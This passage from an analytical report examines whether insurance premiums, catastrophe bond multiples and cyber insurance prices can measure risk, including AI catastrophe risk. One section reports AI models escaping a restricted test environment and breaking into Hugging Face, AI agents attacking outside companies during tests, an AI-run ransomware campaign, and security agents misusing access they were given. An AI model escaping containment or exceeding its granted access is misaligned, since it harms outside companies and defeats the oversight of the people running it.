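Government support then made the remaining prices harder to interpret. Brown, Cummins and colleagues recount that Congress passed the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act in November 2002, and the federal government took on part of the cost of future attacks. After that, a low private premium could mean that insurers expected few attacks or that they expected taxpayers to pay for the worst ones.

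Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, warns that AI insurance could follow the same course. Trout, who works for a company that sells AI insurance, argues that existing policies may already cover catastrophic AI losses that insurers have not priced, and that a disaster could lead insurers to exclude AI suddenly. If so, premiums would understate the risk before the disaster, and many would disappear afterward, when people would most want to measure the risk.

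## Catastrophe bonds and alternative capital: prices compared with published risk estimates

In early 2002, insurers charged 7% to 10% of the amount covered for terrorism insurance, and outsiders had no estimate of the risk to compare with that price. For catastrophe bonds, a modelling company calculates the expected loss on each bond, and investors see this figure before they agree a price. Trade publications report both the expected loss and the price, so anyone can calculate the multiple, defined here as the spread divided by the expected loss.

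### How a catastrophe bond works

An insurer that wants protection (the sponsor) sets up a separate company, which sells bonds to investors and puts their money in safe short-term assets. Each year investors receive the interest on those assets, plus a spread that the sponsor pays them for bearing the risk. If a defined disaster happens, the company hands some or all of the money to the sponsor. Otherwise investors get their principal back, usually after a few years.

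A catastrophe bond's terms define what triggers a payout. Of the record $11.3bn of bonds issued in the second quarter of 2026, 81% used the sponsor's own losses as the trigger, another 15% used an estimate of the whole insurance industry's losses, and about 3% used physical measurements of the event, according to the trade publication Artemis' *Q2 2026 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026). ILS stands for insurance-linked securities, the category that includes catastrophe bonds.

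The riskiest bond of that quarter was Class C of Hestia Re, which covers the home insurer Kin against US storms. It paid a spread of 26% on an expected loss of 13.09%, a multiple of 2.0. An investor with $1m in it would receive $260,000 a year plus interest and lose $130,900 a year on average.

These bonds avoid several problems with ordinary premiums. Investors have already put up the money, so the spread should contain no discount for the risk that an insurer fails, a risk that complicates premiums in Cummins and Danzon's model. Interest on the collateral is separate from the spread, so a change in interest rates does not directly alter the multiple. Froot and O'Connell had to use later storms to help estimate expected losses on old contracts, whereas a bond's published estimate dates from its sale.

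That estimate can still be wrong, and modellers revise their methods. Bury (2025), in *Cat bond investors prepare to navigate softer phase of pricing cycle*, reports that a new thunderstorm model from the modelling company Verisk was raising expected losses on bonds that cover claims accumulated over a year. If such a revision lifts a bond's expected loss from 2.0% to 2.4% and its spread stays at 6%, the multiple drops from 3.0 to 2.5 although the price has not changed.

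### Multiples from 2017 to 2026

The average multiple was 4.54 in 2023, the highest in more than 20 years, according to Artemis' *Cat bond investors secured higher risk-adjusted returns in 2023 as multiple rises* (2024). It fell to 3.71 in 2024, still above every year from 2013 to 2022 (Artemis, *Catastrophe bond ILS market report Q4 2024*). In 2025 the quarterly average fell from 3.54 in the first quarter to 3.14, 2.84 and then 2.44, according to Artemis' *Q4 2025 Catastrophe Bond & ILS Market Report* (2026). The multiple was 2.61 in the first quarter of 2026 and 2.29 in the second.

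Artemis' average multiple is the average spread divided by the average expected loss. That makes it possible to work out both averages for periods in which Artemis gives only the multiple and the spread above expected loss:

| Period | Average expected loss | Average spread | Spread above expected loss | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 3.5% | 6.5% | 3.0 points | 1.9 |
| First half of 2019 | 2.3% | 6.8% | 4.5 points | 2.9 |
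| Third quarter of 2021 | 3.0% | 6.2% | 3.2 points | 2.05 |
| 2023 | 2.0% | 8.9% | 6.9 points | 4.54 |
| 2024 | 2.4% | 8.8% | 6.4 points | 3.71 |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.8% | 6.8% | 4.0 points | 2.44 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 2.9% | 6.6% | 3.7 points | 2.29 |

The bonds' average spread fell by a quarter between 2023 and the second quarter of 2026, while their average expected loss rose by nearly half. Someone who saw only the spreads might wrongly conclude that the bonds had become safer.

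The spread above expected loss is the capital load, and its fall from 6.9 to 3.7 points explains most of the decline in the multiple. The rest comes from the higher average expected loss, since riskier bonds have lower multiples. If the average expected loss had stayed at its 2023 level of 1.96% while the capital load fell to its 2026 level of 3.74 points, the multiple would be 1 + 3.74 ÷ 1.96, or about 2.9. On this calculation, the lower capital load accounts for nearly three quarters of the fall from 4.54 to 2.29. Its real share is probably larger, because a safer bond would normally carry a smaller capital load.

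The highest quarterly multiple on record was 6.87, in the third quarter of 2023, according to Artemis' *Elevated multiples and spreads persist in cat bond market* (2023), but the average expected loss that quarter was only about 1.2%. In the first quarter, the multiple was lower, at 5.52, but the capital load was larger, at 9.4 points compared with 7.2 in the third. So capital was probably most expensive at the start of 2023, and the record multiple later that year came partly from an unusually safe group of bonds.

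Third-quarter figures also come from a small sample. *Catastrophe bond market keeps record pace after above-average Q3* (Evans, 2026) reports that sponsors issued $948m of bonds in the third quarter of 2026, less than a tenth of the amount in the second.

### Rare losses and the mix of bonds

Investors charge higher multiples for rarer losses, as reinsurers do on remote layers. In the second quarters of 2023 and 2024, many bonds with an expected loss below 1% had multiples above 10. A bond with an expected loss of 0.2% and a capital load of 2 points has a multiple of 11. Hestia Re's capital load was more than 12 points, but its expected loss was about the same, so its multiple was only 2.0.

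Dividing the first bond's 2.2% spread by the market's average multiple of 2.29 gives an implied expected loss of about 1%, nearly five times the modelled figure. Cover for an AI catastrophe, whether insurance or the AI catastrophe bonds that some people have proposed, would probably resemble this bond more than Hestia Re.

Grouping the bonds by price hides this pattern. In the second quarter of 2026, the average multiple was between 2.3 and 2.6 in five of the six spread ranges that Artemis uses, and 1.97 in the highest. A low-risk bond with a high multiple can pay the same spread as a riskier bond with a low one, so both fall in the same range, and an observer who knows only the price can't tell them apart.

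The market cycle seems to affect remote risks most. Artemis finds that multiples on the riskiest bonds issued in the first half of each year stayed fairly similar from 2023 to 2026, while those on safer bonds fell. For example, Class C of Herbie Re, the riskiest bond of late 2024, paid 23% on an expected loss of 10.42%. Its multiple of 2.2 was close to Hestia Re's 2.0 a year and a half later. This fits the earlier comparison of reinsurance layers, in which remote layers were more sensitive to the price of capital.

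Because multiples depend heavily on expected loss, a change in the mix of bonds can move the average multiple in the opposite direction to the average capital load. The load fell from 3.01 points in 2017 to 2.58 in the first half of 2018, but the multiple rose from about 1.86 to 1.97 because the new bonds were safer. Artemis' *Cat bond spreads declined but multiples rose in second-quarter of 2018* (2018) attributes the rise mainly to the mix of deals.

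Monthly averages are even less reliable. The multiple went from 3.85 in March 2019 to 2.54 in April, then 2.75 in May and 2.54 in June. Artemis' *Cat bond risk spreads seen to decline in June* (2019) attributes these swings largely to which bonds were issued each month. Later months included more American wind risk, which investors know well, while earlier ones had more specialised risks.

The sponsor's identity may affect prices too. First-time sponsors in the first half of 2026 paid a 38% higher multiple on average than established ones, according to figures from the firm ARCAS reported by Artemis. Some of that gap could come from differences between the bonds, since new sponsors may insure rarer or less familiar risks. But if investors charge extra for an unfamiliar sponsor, prices will make the first bonds to cover any new kind of risk look riskier than they are.

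### How spreads vary with the season

Investors can trade catastrophe bonds after the initial sale, and the market price depends on how many hurricane seasons a bond has left. The fair spread can therefore change a great deal even when nobody's view of hurricane risk has changed. For example, a bond might have an expected loss of 2% per season, all of it between June and November, and 18 months to run on 1 June. Two seasons fall within those 18 months, so its expected loss is about 2.7% a year. On 1 December it has one season in its remaining year, and the expected loss falls to 2% a year. By the following 1 June it has a full season in its remaining six months, and the annual rate rises to 4%.

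The average spread across the catastrophe bond market, as tracked by the fund manager Plenum Investments, fell from 5.48% in late September 2025 to 4.88% in late November, then rose to 5.17% by the end of December, Artemis reports. Plenum's measure of expected loss rose in November, from 2.25% to 2.33%. The 11% drop in spreads between September and November reflected the time of year rather than lower risk.

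Comparing the same month in different years removes most of this effect. Plenum's figures, reported by Artemis, show a capital load of about 2.6 points in late November 2025, more than a point lower than a year earlier, so seasonality cannot explain the fall.

### How much of the variation expected loss explains

Economists have used regressions to separate the effects of different factors on spreads. According to *Modelling Catastrophe Bond Pricing*, Lane and Mahul (2008) were the first to show that the market cycle has a significant effect on spreads, using a regression with expected loss as the main explanatory variable. Dieckmann (2009) used the same linear approach to study how prices changed around Hurricane Katrina, and Braun (2016) applied it to bonds issued from 1997 onwards.

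Artemis' figures show why such a regression needs both variables. In the second quarter of 2026, expected loss explained much of the difference in spreads between bonds. Average multiples were similar in most spread ranges, so bonds that paid twice the spread had roughly twice the expected loss.

Average expected loss explained little of the variation in average spreads between quarters. In the 12 quarters from mid-2023 to mid-2026, the correlation between the two was about −0.4, though 12 observations are too few to establish a negative relationship. Spreads fell over the period even though sponsors issued riskier bonds, because capital became cheaper.

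Comparing two buyers' premiums at the same time is therefore more reliable than comparing one buyer's premiums at two different times. If two AI developers bought identical cover from the same insurers in the same month, the difference between their premiums would be a better guide to their relative risk than a rise in either premium over three years. Even then, the difference would reflect how well the insurers knew each company.

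### Alternative capital from 2012 to 2022

Alternative capital is money that pension funds and other investors put directly into insurance risk, and catastrophe bonds are one of the main ways they do this. The actuarial consultancy Milliman compared bonds issued in 2011 and 2012 with those from the next two years, when this money was growing fast. Spreads fell significantly at every level of expected loss. This is stronger evidence than a falling average multiple, because the comparison holds modelled risk constant.

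Spreads kept falling, and the average multiple reached a low of 1.65 in the third quarter of 2017. Hurricanes Harvey, Irma and Maria then caused the heaviest losses in the history of catastrophe bonds. The capital load on new bonds still fell, although in the capacity-constraint model prices should jump after such a loss. Artemis' *Catastrophe bond market sees record start to 2018* (2018) reports that sponsors issued a record $12.56bn of bonds in 2017 and another $4.24bn in the first quarter of 2018. Artemis estimated that the total stock of alternative capital had passed $100bn.

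Prices eventually rose after a second year of heavy losses. By the first half of 2019, the capital load had reached 4.5 points and the multiple 2.9. Artemis links the increase to a decline in alternative capital and to investors' demand for higher returns. Intelligent Insurer's *Cat bond issuance reaches $9.7bn in 2018, rate hardening expected* (2019) reports that the reinsurer Swiss Re predicted such a rise after 18 months of above-average losses. New money therefore delayed and reduced the price increase.

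The increase also faded without a long crisis. Average multiples fell quarter by quarter from the third quarter of 2020 to 2.05 in the third quarter of 2021. Anyone who used the 2019 average multiple to infer expected loss from 2021 spreads would have underestimated it by about 30%.

### The hard market after Hurricane Ian

Hurricane Ian hit Florida in September 2022, when investment losses were already shrinking reinsurers' capital. This time alternative capital did not hold prices down. The average spread on new bonds was around 11.5% in the first quarter of 2023. Capital load made up 9.4 points of that, almost three times its level in the third quarter of 2021.

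Part of this rise could reflect changes in investors' beliefs that the published estimates did not include. US rebuilding costs have risen about 5% a year since 2021, according to Verisk (2026), so investors had some reason to think existing models understated future claims. Tomunen's estimates for the period after Hurricane Katrina had the same weakness.

Scarce capital is a more plausible explanation than changed beliefs for most of the rise in spreads, though perhaps not for all of it. If investors always wanted the 2.29 times expected loss that they accepted in mid-2026, the average spread of 2023 would imply that they then expected twice the losses that the models predicted. They would have had to abandon that belief within three years, even though insured losses exceeded $100bn in each of those years.

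High prices attracted new money. A market participant quoted by the risk managers' association GARP (2025) says that wider spreads after Hurricanes Helene and Milton in autumn 2024 brought in more investors. Any such widening was short-lived on newly issued bonds, whose average spread fell from about 9.3% in the third quarter of 2024 to 7.8% in the fourth. Outstanding bonds grew from $49.5bn at the end of 2024 to $65.6bn in June 2026.

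Sales of individual bonds show more closely how this money affects prices. A sponsor first announces a target size and a range for the spread, then adjusts both as investors place orders. In the second quarter of 2026, final spreads averaged 10.2% below the middle of the initial range, and bonds ended up 31.6% larger than planned. In the last quarter of 2023, final spreads were 2.7% above the middle of the range.

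Investors usually have the same modelled expected loss throughout such a sale, and the sale is too short for beliefs about hurricanes to change much. An increase in the supply of capital should produce more cover at a lower price. The exact percentage is less informative, because sponsors may deliberately start with a high price range to attract interest.

Andy Palmer, who structures catastrophe bonds at Swiss Re, also attributes the fall in spreads to new money. He told Bloomberg that capital had flowed into the market and "resulted in spread tightening" (Insurance Journal, *Catastrophe-Bond Risk Premia Drop to Rates Last Seen in 2022*, 2026).

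By late August 2026, the average spread in Plenum's data was 5.05%, while the expected loss was the highest since the series began in 2010 (Artemis, 2026). Spreads fell another 9.5% in September (Evans, 2026, *Cat bond risk spreads fall 9.5% in September*). Autumn spreads are normally low, but in October they reached their lowest level since 2017 (Evans, 2026, *Cat bond risk spreads fall to lowest level since 2017*). They continued to fall in November, apart from a slight rise in the last week (Evans, 2026, *Cat bond risk spreads fall further in November*).

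### Conventional reinsurance prices

Catastrophe bonds cover only a small part of the risk that insurers pass on, but ordinary reinsurance prices have followed a similar path. The broker Guy Carpenter, which became Marsh Re in September 2026, has tracked average rates on line since 1990. Artemis' *Guy Carpenter Global Property Catastrophe Rate-On-Line Index* shows a 16% fall in 2026 up to the July renewals, the largest annual fall since the late 1990s. The index was then 23% below its 2024 peak and almost 32% above its 2017 low, which implies that rates rose by about 70% from 2017 to 2024.

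Guy Carpenter attributes the latest decline to low losses, plentiful capacity and reinsurers' growing appetite for risk. Swiss Re estimates that insured losses from natural catastrophes were $42bn in the first half of 2026, the lowest first-half total since 2020 (Artemis, *Global insured cat losses reach $42bn in H1 2026*). Low claims add to reinsurers' surplus, which fits the capacity-constraint model.

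Rates on line have fallen less than the capital load on catastrophe bonds. Between the second quarters of 2024 and 2026, the load on new bonds (their spread minus expected loss) fell by almost half, from 7.3 to 3.7 percentage points, while their whole spread fell by about 31%. Expected loss does not fall when capital gets cheaper, so an index of whole premiums understates changes in the price of capital, even if the risk stays the same.

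### Falling prices and rising modelled losses

Modelled risk rose while reinsurance became cheaper. Verisk, the parent of the modelling company AIR, estimates that natural catastrophes will cost insurers $171bn in an average year, up from its estimate of $152bn a year earlier. Combined with a 16% fall in rates, this 12.5% rise in modelled losses would suggest that reinsurance had become 25% cheaper relative to risk.

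That figure is only approximate, because the two series measure different things. Guy Carpenter's index tracks what insurers pay for cover under comparable programmes and does not adjust for risk. Verisk's total covers the whole world and grows whenever people build or insure more property. Property exposure has risen about 7% a year since 2021. If reinsurance limits grew at the same rate, modelled losses rose only about 5% relative to cover, and the risk-adjusted price fell 20%. If that remaining 5% came from better models rather than greater risk, the price fell 16%.

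Reinsurers also do not cover all the losses in Verisk's total. Severe thunderstorms make up 40% of that total and tropical cyclones 27%. Insurers have kept more of the cost of smaller events since reinsurers raised retentions in January 2023. An industry executive quoted by S&P Global said those retentions did not change for many buyers at the January 2026 renewal.

A contract with a fixed retention becomes riskier as rebuilding costs rise. If the same hurricane costs 7% more than a year ago, cover for losses above $200m will pay for storms that would previously have cost only $187m. If the contract's price also falls, the discount relative to risk is larger than the price cut. A buyer who raises the retention in line with rebuilding costs avoids this effect.

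The reinsurers' own budgets suggest a smaller increase in risk. A group of large reinsurers budgeted about $21bn for catastrophe losses in 2026, the same as in 2025, according to S&P Global's *Global Reinsurers Keep Natural Catastrophe Exposure Under Control*. This is only weak evidence that the risk was unchanged, because a reinsurer's budget depends on how much business it expects to write as well as on its view of the hazard. But it gives no reason to think that the risk fell by anything like 16%.

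Contracts that began in June or July may have been less risky than usual if forecasts of a quiet 2026 hurricane season were right. This could explain some of the mid-year price cuts, but it explains little of the overall decline, because Guy Carpenter's index had already fallen 12% in January, well before the season.

The 2025 hurricane season gave investors little reason to think hurricanes had become less of a threat. No hurricane made landfall in the United States that year, for the first time in a decade, but adding one year without landfalls to records going back to 1900 lowers the estimated yearly average by less than 1%. Verisk warns that a quiet season can lead markets to behave "as if risk has eased". Verisk sells catastrophe models and benefits when insurers take them seriously, but this calculation supports its point.

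The contrast between the two series shows that reinsurance prices can fall sharply in a year when none of the available estimates of long-term risk has fallen. An observer who used the price index to track hurricane risk through 2026 would have got the direction of change wrong. The contrast does not precisely measure how much cheaper capital has become.

### Expectations for January 2027

Most property catastrophe reinsurance contracts outside Florida and Japan start on 1 January, and the industry expects further price cuts. Respondents to a Moody's survey thought prices would most likely fall by 7.5% to 15% in 2027 (Evans, 2026, *Property reinsurance prices most likely to fall 7.5% to 15% in 2027*). By November the trade press was reporting cuts of at least 10% (for example, Green, 2026, *Reinsurers face 10%+ cuts on Jan. 1*).

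A 10% cut would leave Guy Carpenter's index about 31% below its 2024 peak and 19% above its 2017 low. A 15% cut would leave it 12% above that low. The real cost of cover could fall further than these figures imply, because terms are also becoming more generous. Evans (2026) reports in *60% expect property cat rates to fall, 86% expect T&Cs to loosen* that 60% of respondents to a survey by the rating agency Fitch expected lower catastrophe rates and 86% expected looser terms.

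Bender (2026), in *Global Reinsurance Pricing to Remain Under Pressure Through 2027*, expects the pressure on prices to last through 2027. A very large loss could end it sooner. The size of any rebound would depend on whether investors replaced the lost money as readily as they did in 2017 or demanded the much higher returns of 2023. Either response could happen without a change in the modelled chance of the next disaster.

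## Cyber insurance prices since 2020

Cyber insurance covers losses from hacking, data theft and ransomware, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment. Cyber insurers have much less data to guide their prices than investors in hurricane bonds, who can use models based on more than a century of storms. Most of the claims history is recent, the technology changes fast, and a single flaw in popular software can cause losses at thousands of policyholders at once. Frontier AI shares these features, so cyber insurance is probably the nearest recent precedent for AI cover.

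Cyber insurance is an imperfect match for AI catastrophe cover because most cyber claims are for fairly frequent, moderate losses. Scarce capital should therefore affect cyber prices less than the price of AI catastrophe cover.

### Price changes and claims

Marsh's index compares each quarter's policy prices with those a year earlier, and is skewed towards larger companies. The figures below up to early 2022 come from Marsh's *Global insurance markets*, ProgramBusiness and Insurance Journal (2022). Later figures come from S&P Global, Hemenway and Insurance Journal's *Q4 Global Commercial Insurance Rates Drop 4%, in 6th Quarterly Decline*.

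| Quarter | Change in price from a year earlier | Claims and attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Q2 2021 | US +56%, UK +35% | Ransomware claims rising |
| Q3 2021 | US +96%, UK +73% | Ransomware claims rising |
| Q4 2021 | US +130%, UK +92% | Ransomware claims still rising, with more stolen data and lost business |
| Q1 2022 | US +110%, UK +102% | Ransomware claims still rising; war in Ukraine |
| Q1 to Q4 2023 | Global +11%, +1%, −2%, −3% | Follows a relatively quiet year for attacks |
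| Q1 2024 | Global −6% | Ransomware attacks increasing again |
| Q4 2025 | Global −7%, US −3% | Cyber events becoming more frequent |
| Q1 2026 | US close to 0%, UK −7% | Claims rising in number and cost |
| Q3 2026 | Global −4%, US 0% | AI agents break into outside companies' systems |

Each figure measures the change over a full year, so the periods for neighbouring quarters overlap. The average US client paid a little over twice as much in early 2022 as in early 2021. Compounding the four US increases as if they were successive quarterly rises would wrongly give an almost fifteenfold increase.

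The later falls are small by comparison. A price that rises 130% and then falls 7% a year for four years is still 72% above where it started. In mid-2026 Serena France-Hayhurst, who places UK cyber insurance at Marsh, told S&P Global that prices were still above their pre-2019 levels.

### Causes of the hard market

Marsh attributed the US price rises mainly to more frequent and more severe ransomware claims. Those claims were direct evidence about the risk, so part of the rises must reflect what insurers learned from them.

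Capital was available while cyber prices were rising, but investors and insurers were putting it elsewhere. Across all commercial lines, price increases slowed from 22% in the last quarter of 2020 to 13% a year later, while increases in cyber accelerated, which does not fit a general shortage of capital. In the quarter when US cyber prices rose 130%, the price of directors' and officers' cover for listed US companies rose only 6%, and Marsh reports that new capacity was increasing competition for that business.

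Insurers could still have been short of capacity for cyber alone, as reinsurers seem to have been for Florida hurricanes in 2006. Marsh cites both reduced capacity and ransomware as reasons for a 65% price rise in continental Europe, and describes a "marked reduction in capacity" in the Pacific region. European buyers kept more of the risk. Insurance Journal reported that the war in Ukraine added to worries in early 2022 about attacks that hit many policyholders at once, and that many insurers tried to tighten their terms.

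Reinsurance was probably part of the problem. In *Higher risks, higher prices in 2021*, Rogers and Shute suggested that catastrophe bonds and similar contracts could give cyber insurers another source of capacity. The link between reinsurance and cover is clearer in the later soft market. *AM Best Maintains Stable Outlook for Global Cyber Insurance Market* reports that extra reinsurance then let insurers offer broader cover and higher limits.

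Premium totals give a rough idea of how much cover companies bought. The *Report on the Cybersecurity Insurance Market* (2025) from NAIC, the association of US state insurance regulators, shows that premiums grew by nearly 61% in 2021. The US price rises in the table average 94% for the last three quarters of that year. If every buyer had paid 94% more, insurers would have sold about a sixth less cover. The true fall was probably smaller, since premiums for stand-alone cyber policies grew 91%. A rise in demand alone is therefore unlikely to explain the higher prices, because it would have led companies to buy more cover.

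Prices could rise without an increase in cover either because capacity was scarce or because insurers raised their estimates of the probability of a loss. The later decline in prices, at 7% a year, suggests that risk was the larger cause. If a temporary shortage had doubled prices, they should have roughly halved once capacity returned, but at that rate halving would take more than nine years. The slow decline suggests that either expected claims had risen permanently or insurers had charged too little for years before 2020, in which case the hard market corrected the underpricing.

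### Why prices fell

Cyber prices started falling in the third quarter of 2023, a year before Marsh's average for all lines, so the first falls probably had a cause specific to cyber. Jess Fung of Guy Carpenter said that a relatively quiet 2022 for attacks had pushed rates down in 2023, according to *Cyber insurance costs expected to rise as loss ratios worsen* (2025). Better security may also have contributed. During the hard market, underwriters asked for more information and looked closely at how well companies protected their systems, which gave buyers a reason to improve their security.

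Loss ratios offer some support for this. If prices fall 5% a year for three years while claims on the same cover stay constant, a loss ratio of 50% rises to about 58%. Risk & Insurance's *Global Cyber Insurance Market Holds Stable Outlook Despite Softening Rates* (2026) reports that the rating agency AM Best found loss ratios had risen only slightly over the last three years and says the business has remained profitable. This suggests that claims per unit of cover also fell, though by less than prices did. Insurers can still report more claims in total because they have more customers.

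But those loss ratios may turn out to be too low. AM Best sees signs that US insurers will eventually have to raise their estimates of past claims (Hemenway, 2026, *US Cyber Insurance Market Sees Flat Premium*). Third-party claims, such as lawsuits by people whose data a company lost, are a growing share of the total and can take years to settle.

From 2024 onwards, plentiful capacity explains falling prices better than lower risk does. Marsh's larger UK clients paid 12% less in the first quarter of 2024, during what Dyson (2024) calls a resurgence in ransomware attacks. Insurers expected worsening loss ratios to push prices up in 2025, but prices kept falling. Marsh said prices fell 7% at the end of that year because new capital had intensified competition, even though cyber events were becoming more frequent.

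Tokio Marine HCC's *cyber market report 2024* (2024) says that US insurers also relaxed their eligibility criteria, widened cover and reduced deductibles. As prices fell, insurers were therefore weakening the security requirements that may have helped to reduce claims.

Prices also differed between buyers in ways that are hard to attribute to risk. In early 2026, US prices were almost flat, while UK prices fell 7% on average and 19% for companies with revenues of £1bn to £5bn. France-Hayhurst described fierce competition, especially for first-time buyers. Lawsuits may explain some of the difference between the two countries, but they can hardly explain why prices fell more for large UK companies than the UK average.

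The 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover showed how much damage a cyberattack can do, but it cost insurers little. It stopped production for more than a month and left many small suppliers unable to sell to the company. Insurers responded by designing new cover for suppliers, but prices did not rise. This was partly because some victims of that year's major attacks had little or no insurance, and perhaps also because insurers had already expected attacks of this size. A premium index that moves only when insurers pay claims will miss losses that fall on uninsured companies.

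### Cyber catastrophe bonds and the novelty premium

The first cyber catastrophe bonds appeared in 2023, and sponsors issued $415m of them that year (Hintze 2024, *Cyber Risks Spark Optimism in Cat Bond Market*). Like hurricane bonds, they have a modelled expected loss. AM Best put their multiples at 10 to 11 in 2024 and 5 to 8.5 by April 2026. It uses the term "novelty premium" for the extra return that investors demanded for an unfamiliar risk.

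Measuring the novelty premium requires comparing a cyber bond with a hurricane bond of similar expected loss from around the same date. A high multiple alone does not show that this premium exists. The Geneva Association, an insurance industry research body, found in discussions with market participants that investors in cyber bonds usually want exposure to extreme but rare events, and ordinary catastrophe bonds that cover rare events can also have multiples above 10.

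Market participants disagree about how much of the novelty premium in cyber catastrophe bonds remains. AM Best thinks it has shrunk but not disappeared, according to Artemis' *Novelty premium in cyber cat bonds has reduced*. Artemis' *Cyber cat bond “innovation premium” largely eroded* reports that executives at Gallagher Securities saw little or none of it in the bonds sold in late 2025. They attributed this partly to the "weight of capital" looking for investments.

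Most of the decline in cyber multiples looks like part of the general fall in the price of capital. More money in the market should lower multiples on all catastrophe bonds, whereas if investors had mainly learned more about cyber risk, cyber multiples should have fallen relative to the rest. The midpoint of AM Best's range for cyber bonds fell from 10.5 to 6.75, while the average multiple on all catastrophe bonds fell from 3.71 in 2024 to 2.61 in early 2026. Cyber multiples therefore went from 2.8 to 2.6 times the market average. This comparison is rough because AM Best's ranges are wide and the mix of bonds may have changed.

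As with hurricanes, investors can't have learned much from a few years without payouts. Suppose they thought in 2023 that a bond's yearly chance of loss was equally likely to be 1% or 2%. Three years without a loss would lower the probability that it was 2% from 50% to about 49%. They could have learned more from better models, or from studying the contracts and the companies behind them.

Cheap reinsurance has since reduced the need for cyber bonds. By September 2026, sponsors had issued no cyber bonds that year in the widely traded Rule 144A format, according to Artemis' *ILS will return to the cyber conversation in time* (2026). Willard (2026), in *Cyber ILS primed for future growth if traditional capacity constraints emerge*, also reports that ample conventional reinsurance was limiting the market. Almost no new cyber bond prices were therefore available after the AI incidents of that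 summer.

Even regular prices might not have reflected the relevant change in risk. The investment manager Man Group argued in July 2026 that existing cyber bonds could withstand the effects of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, a model skilled at finding software flaws, because the bonds pay out only for a single very large event (Artemis' *Catastrophe bonds and insurance-linked securities news*). A thousand extra small attacks could be expensive for insurers without triggering any of these bonds.

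### After the AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped a restricted environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By late August, Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed that their AI agents had attacked outside companies during tests. None of the incidents caused reported damage, according to Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026).

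Cyber prices showed no clear response. They fell 4% worldwide in the third quarter. US prices stopped falling, but they had fallen only 3% in late 2025 and were already nearly flat in the first quarter of 2026. France-Hayhurst had also noticed that new capacity was arriving more slowly before the Hugging Face break-in. *Cyber rates keep falling* (Snape, 2026) links the approaching end of the US soft market to rising loss ratios.

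The third-quarter figures would show only a large reaction. If insurers had raised all their prices by 10% from the beginning of August, and renewals were spread evenly over the quarter, the index would have been nearly seven points higher. A 2% increase would have added just over one point. The data are inconsistent with anything like the jump of 2021, but insurers may have raised prices by a few per cent.

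Insurers also had reasons to wait. William Altman of CyberCube, which models cyber risk, called a separate ransomware campaign run largely by an AI agent "an early signal to weigh in pricing, not yet a trend of losses" (Snape, 2026, *Agentic AI attacks could drive higher cyber claim frequency, experts warn*). The launch of Claude Mythos had already put the industry on guard, so underwriters may have learned less from the break-in than the public did. As with Jaguar Land Rover, they had a public warning but few additional claims, unlike in 2021, when they had the claims and prices doubled.

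Marsh's index may also track the wrong premiums. Altman expects AI to make attacks so cheap that criminals target smaller businesses that were previously not worth the effort, but the index leans towards large companies, and many small ones buy no cyber insurance. Some losses will also fall on property and liability policies whose prices never allowed for cyber risk. *Cyber premiums are falling as AI attacks accelerate* (Recamara, 2026) highlights this problem. Finally, cyber premiums are paid by potential victims, so if an AI developer's model became more dangerous, the effect would be spread thinly over thousands of other companies' premiums.

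Policy wording changed more visibly than prices. Hemenway reports closer scrutiny of AI-related cyber exposures in the third quarter. Insurers mostly clarified how existing policies apply to AI, and few added exclusions. QBE, for example, says its policies still cover conventional cyber incidents that result from AI-related events. Beazley is developing new cover.

The difficult cases involve AI agents that misuse access a company deliberately gave them. An agent deployed to fix security flaws might exploit one and expose sensitive data, with no outside attacker involved. If an insurer cuts its price by 4% and also agrees to cover such losses, the real cost of cover falls by more than the 4% that a price index records.

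Some insurers are discussing exclusions for events in which one AI model contributes to losses at many companies at once. If insurers adopt these exclusions because they have become more worried about AI, premiums could fall sharply. For example, if an insurer has a 0.2% yearly chance of losing $1bn in such an event, its expected loss is $2m a year. If it also holds $1bn of capital solely against that event and investors want 4% a year for bearing the risk, the capital costs another $40m a year. Excluding the event would remove about $42m from the insurer's yearly costs.

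## The market for AI insurance and the proposals to read its prices

Cyber insurers mostly still cover incidents that involve AI, but many insurers want to remove AI from general business policies. More than 60 property and casualty insurers applied for AI exclusions in 2026, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (Allen, 2026), a paper for the Washington think tank CSIS. State regulators have approved over 80% of such requests. A few specialists have begun to sell AI cover separately, and several proposals would use its price to judge how dangerous AI is.

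### Exclusions from general policies

Some of the exclusions are very broad. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to stop covering claims that involve "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a plaintiff's unproven allegation could be enough to remove cover. But insurers do not always use the exclusions they obtain. AIG, for example, said it had no current plans to apply the one it obtained.

Allen reproduces a Geneva Association table that shows whether eight types of corporate insurance cover 14 kinds of AI loss. Of the 112 combinations, 90 are excluded, nine have limited cover and 13 have full cover. The table overstates how much cover has disappeared, because many of the 90 would be excluded even without AI. An employment policy, for example, does not normally cover a data breach. Product and general liability policies still cover injuries and physical damage from faulty AI, which could include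 some catastrophes.

Premiums on general policies contain almost no information about AI risk, whether or not the policies exclude AI. The broker Lockton Re said in February 2026 that general liability insurers do not model or price AI risks. A July 2026 report from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance, estimated that over 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in policies that covered the agents although no one had priced that coverage. If insurers charge nothing for AI risk, excluding it should hardly lower the premium.

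Insurers are adding these exclusions in a soft market, when they are loosening most other terms, so a general shortage of capital is an unlikely cause. Allen attributes the exclusions to insurers' inability to price AI and to the number of lawsuits, which rose more than tenfold from a low base between 2021 and 2025. Many of those suits concern copyright, defamation or harm to individual chatbot users. An insurer could reasonably stop covering them without having any view about an AI catastrophe.

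Insurers also worry about receiving many claims at once. Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon told the Financial Times that insurers cannot afford a mistake by one AI provider that causes 1,000 or 10,000 losses. An insurer needs more capital to cover customers who all depend on the same model than to cover customers whose losses are independent. Capacity for AI can therefore be scarce even when capacity for most other risks is plentiful, as happened with Florida hurricane insurance in 2006.

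### Specialist AI cover

Allen describes several products that cover AI explicitly:

| Seller | What the policy covers | Highest limit Allen gives |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re | An AI system that performs worse than an agreed threshold | – |
| Armilla | Poor performance, false output and regulatory violations | $25m |
| AIUC | AI risks of companies such as the voice-AI firm ElevenLabs | $50m |
| Testudo | Lawsuits against medium and large companies that use generative AI | – |
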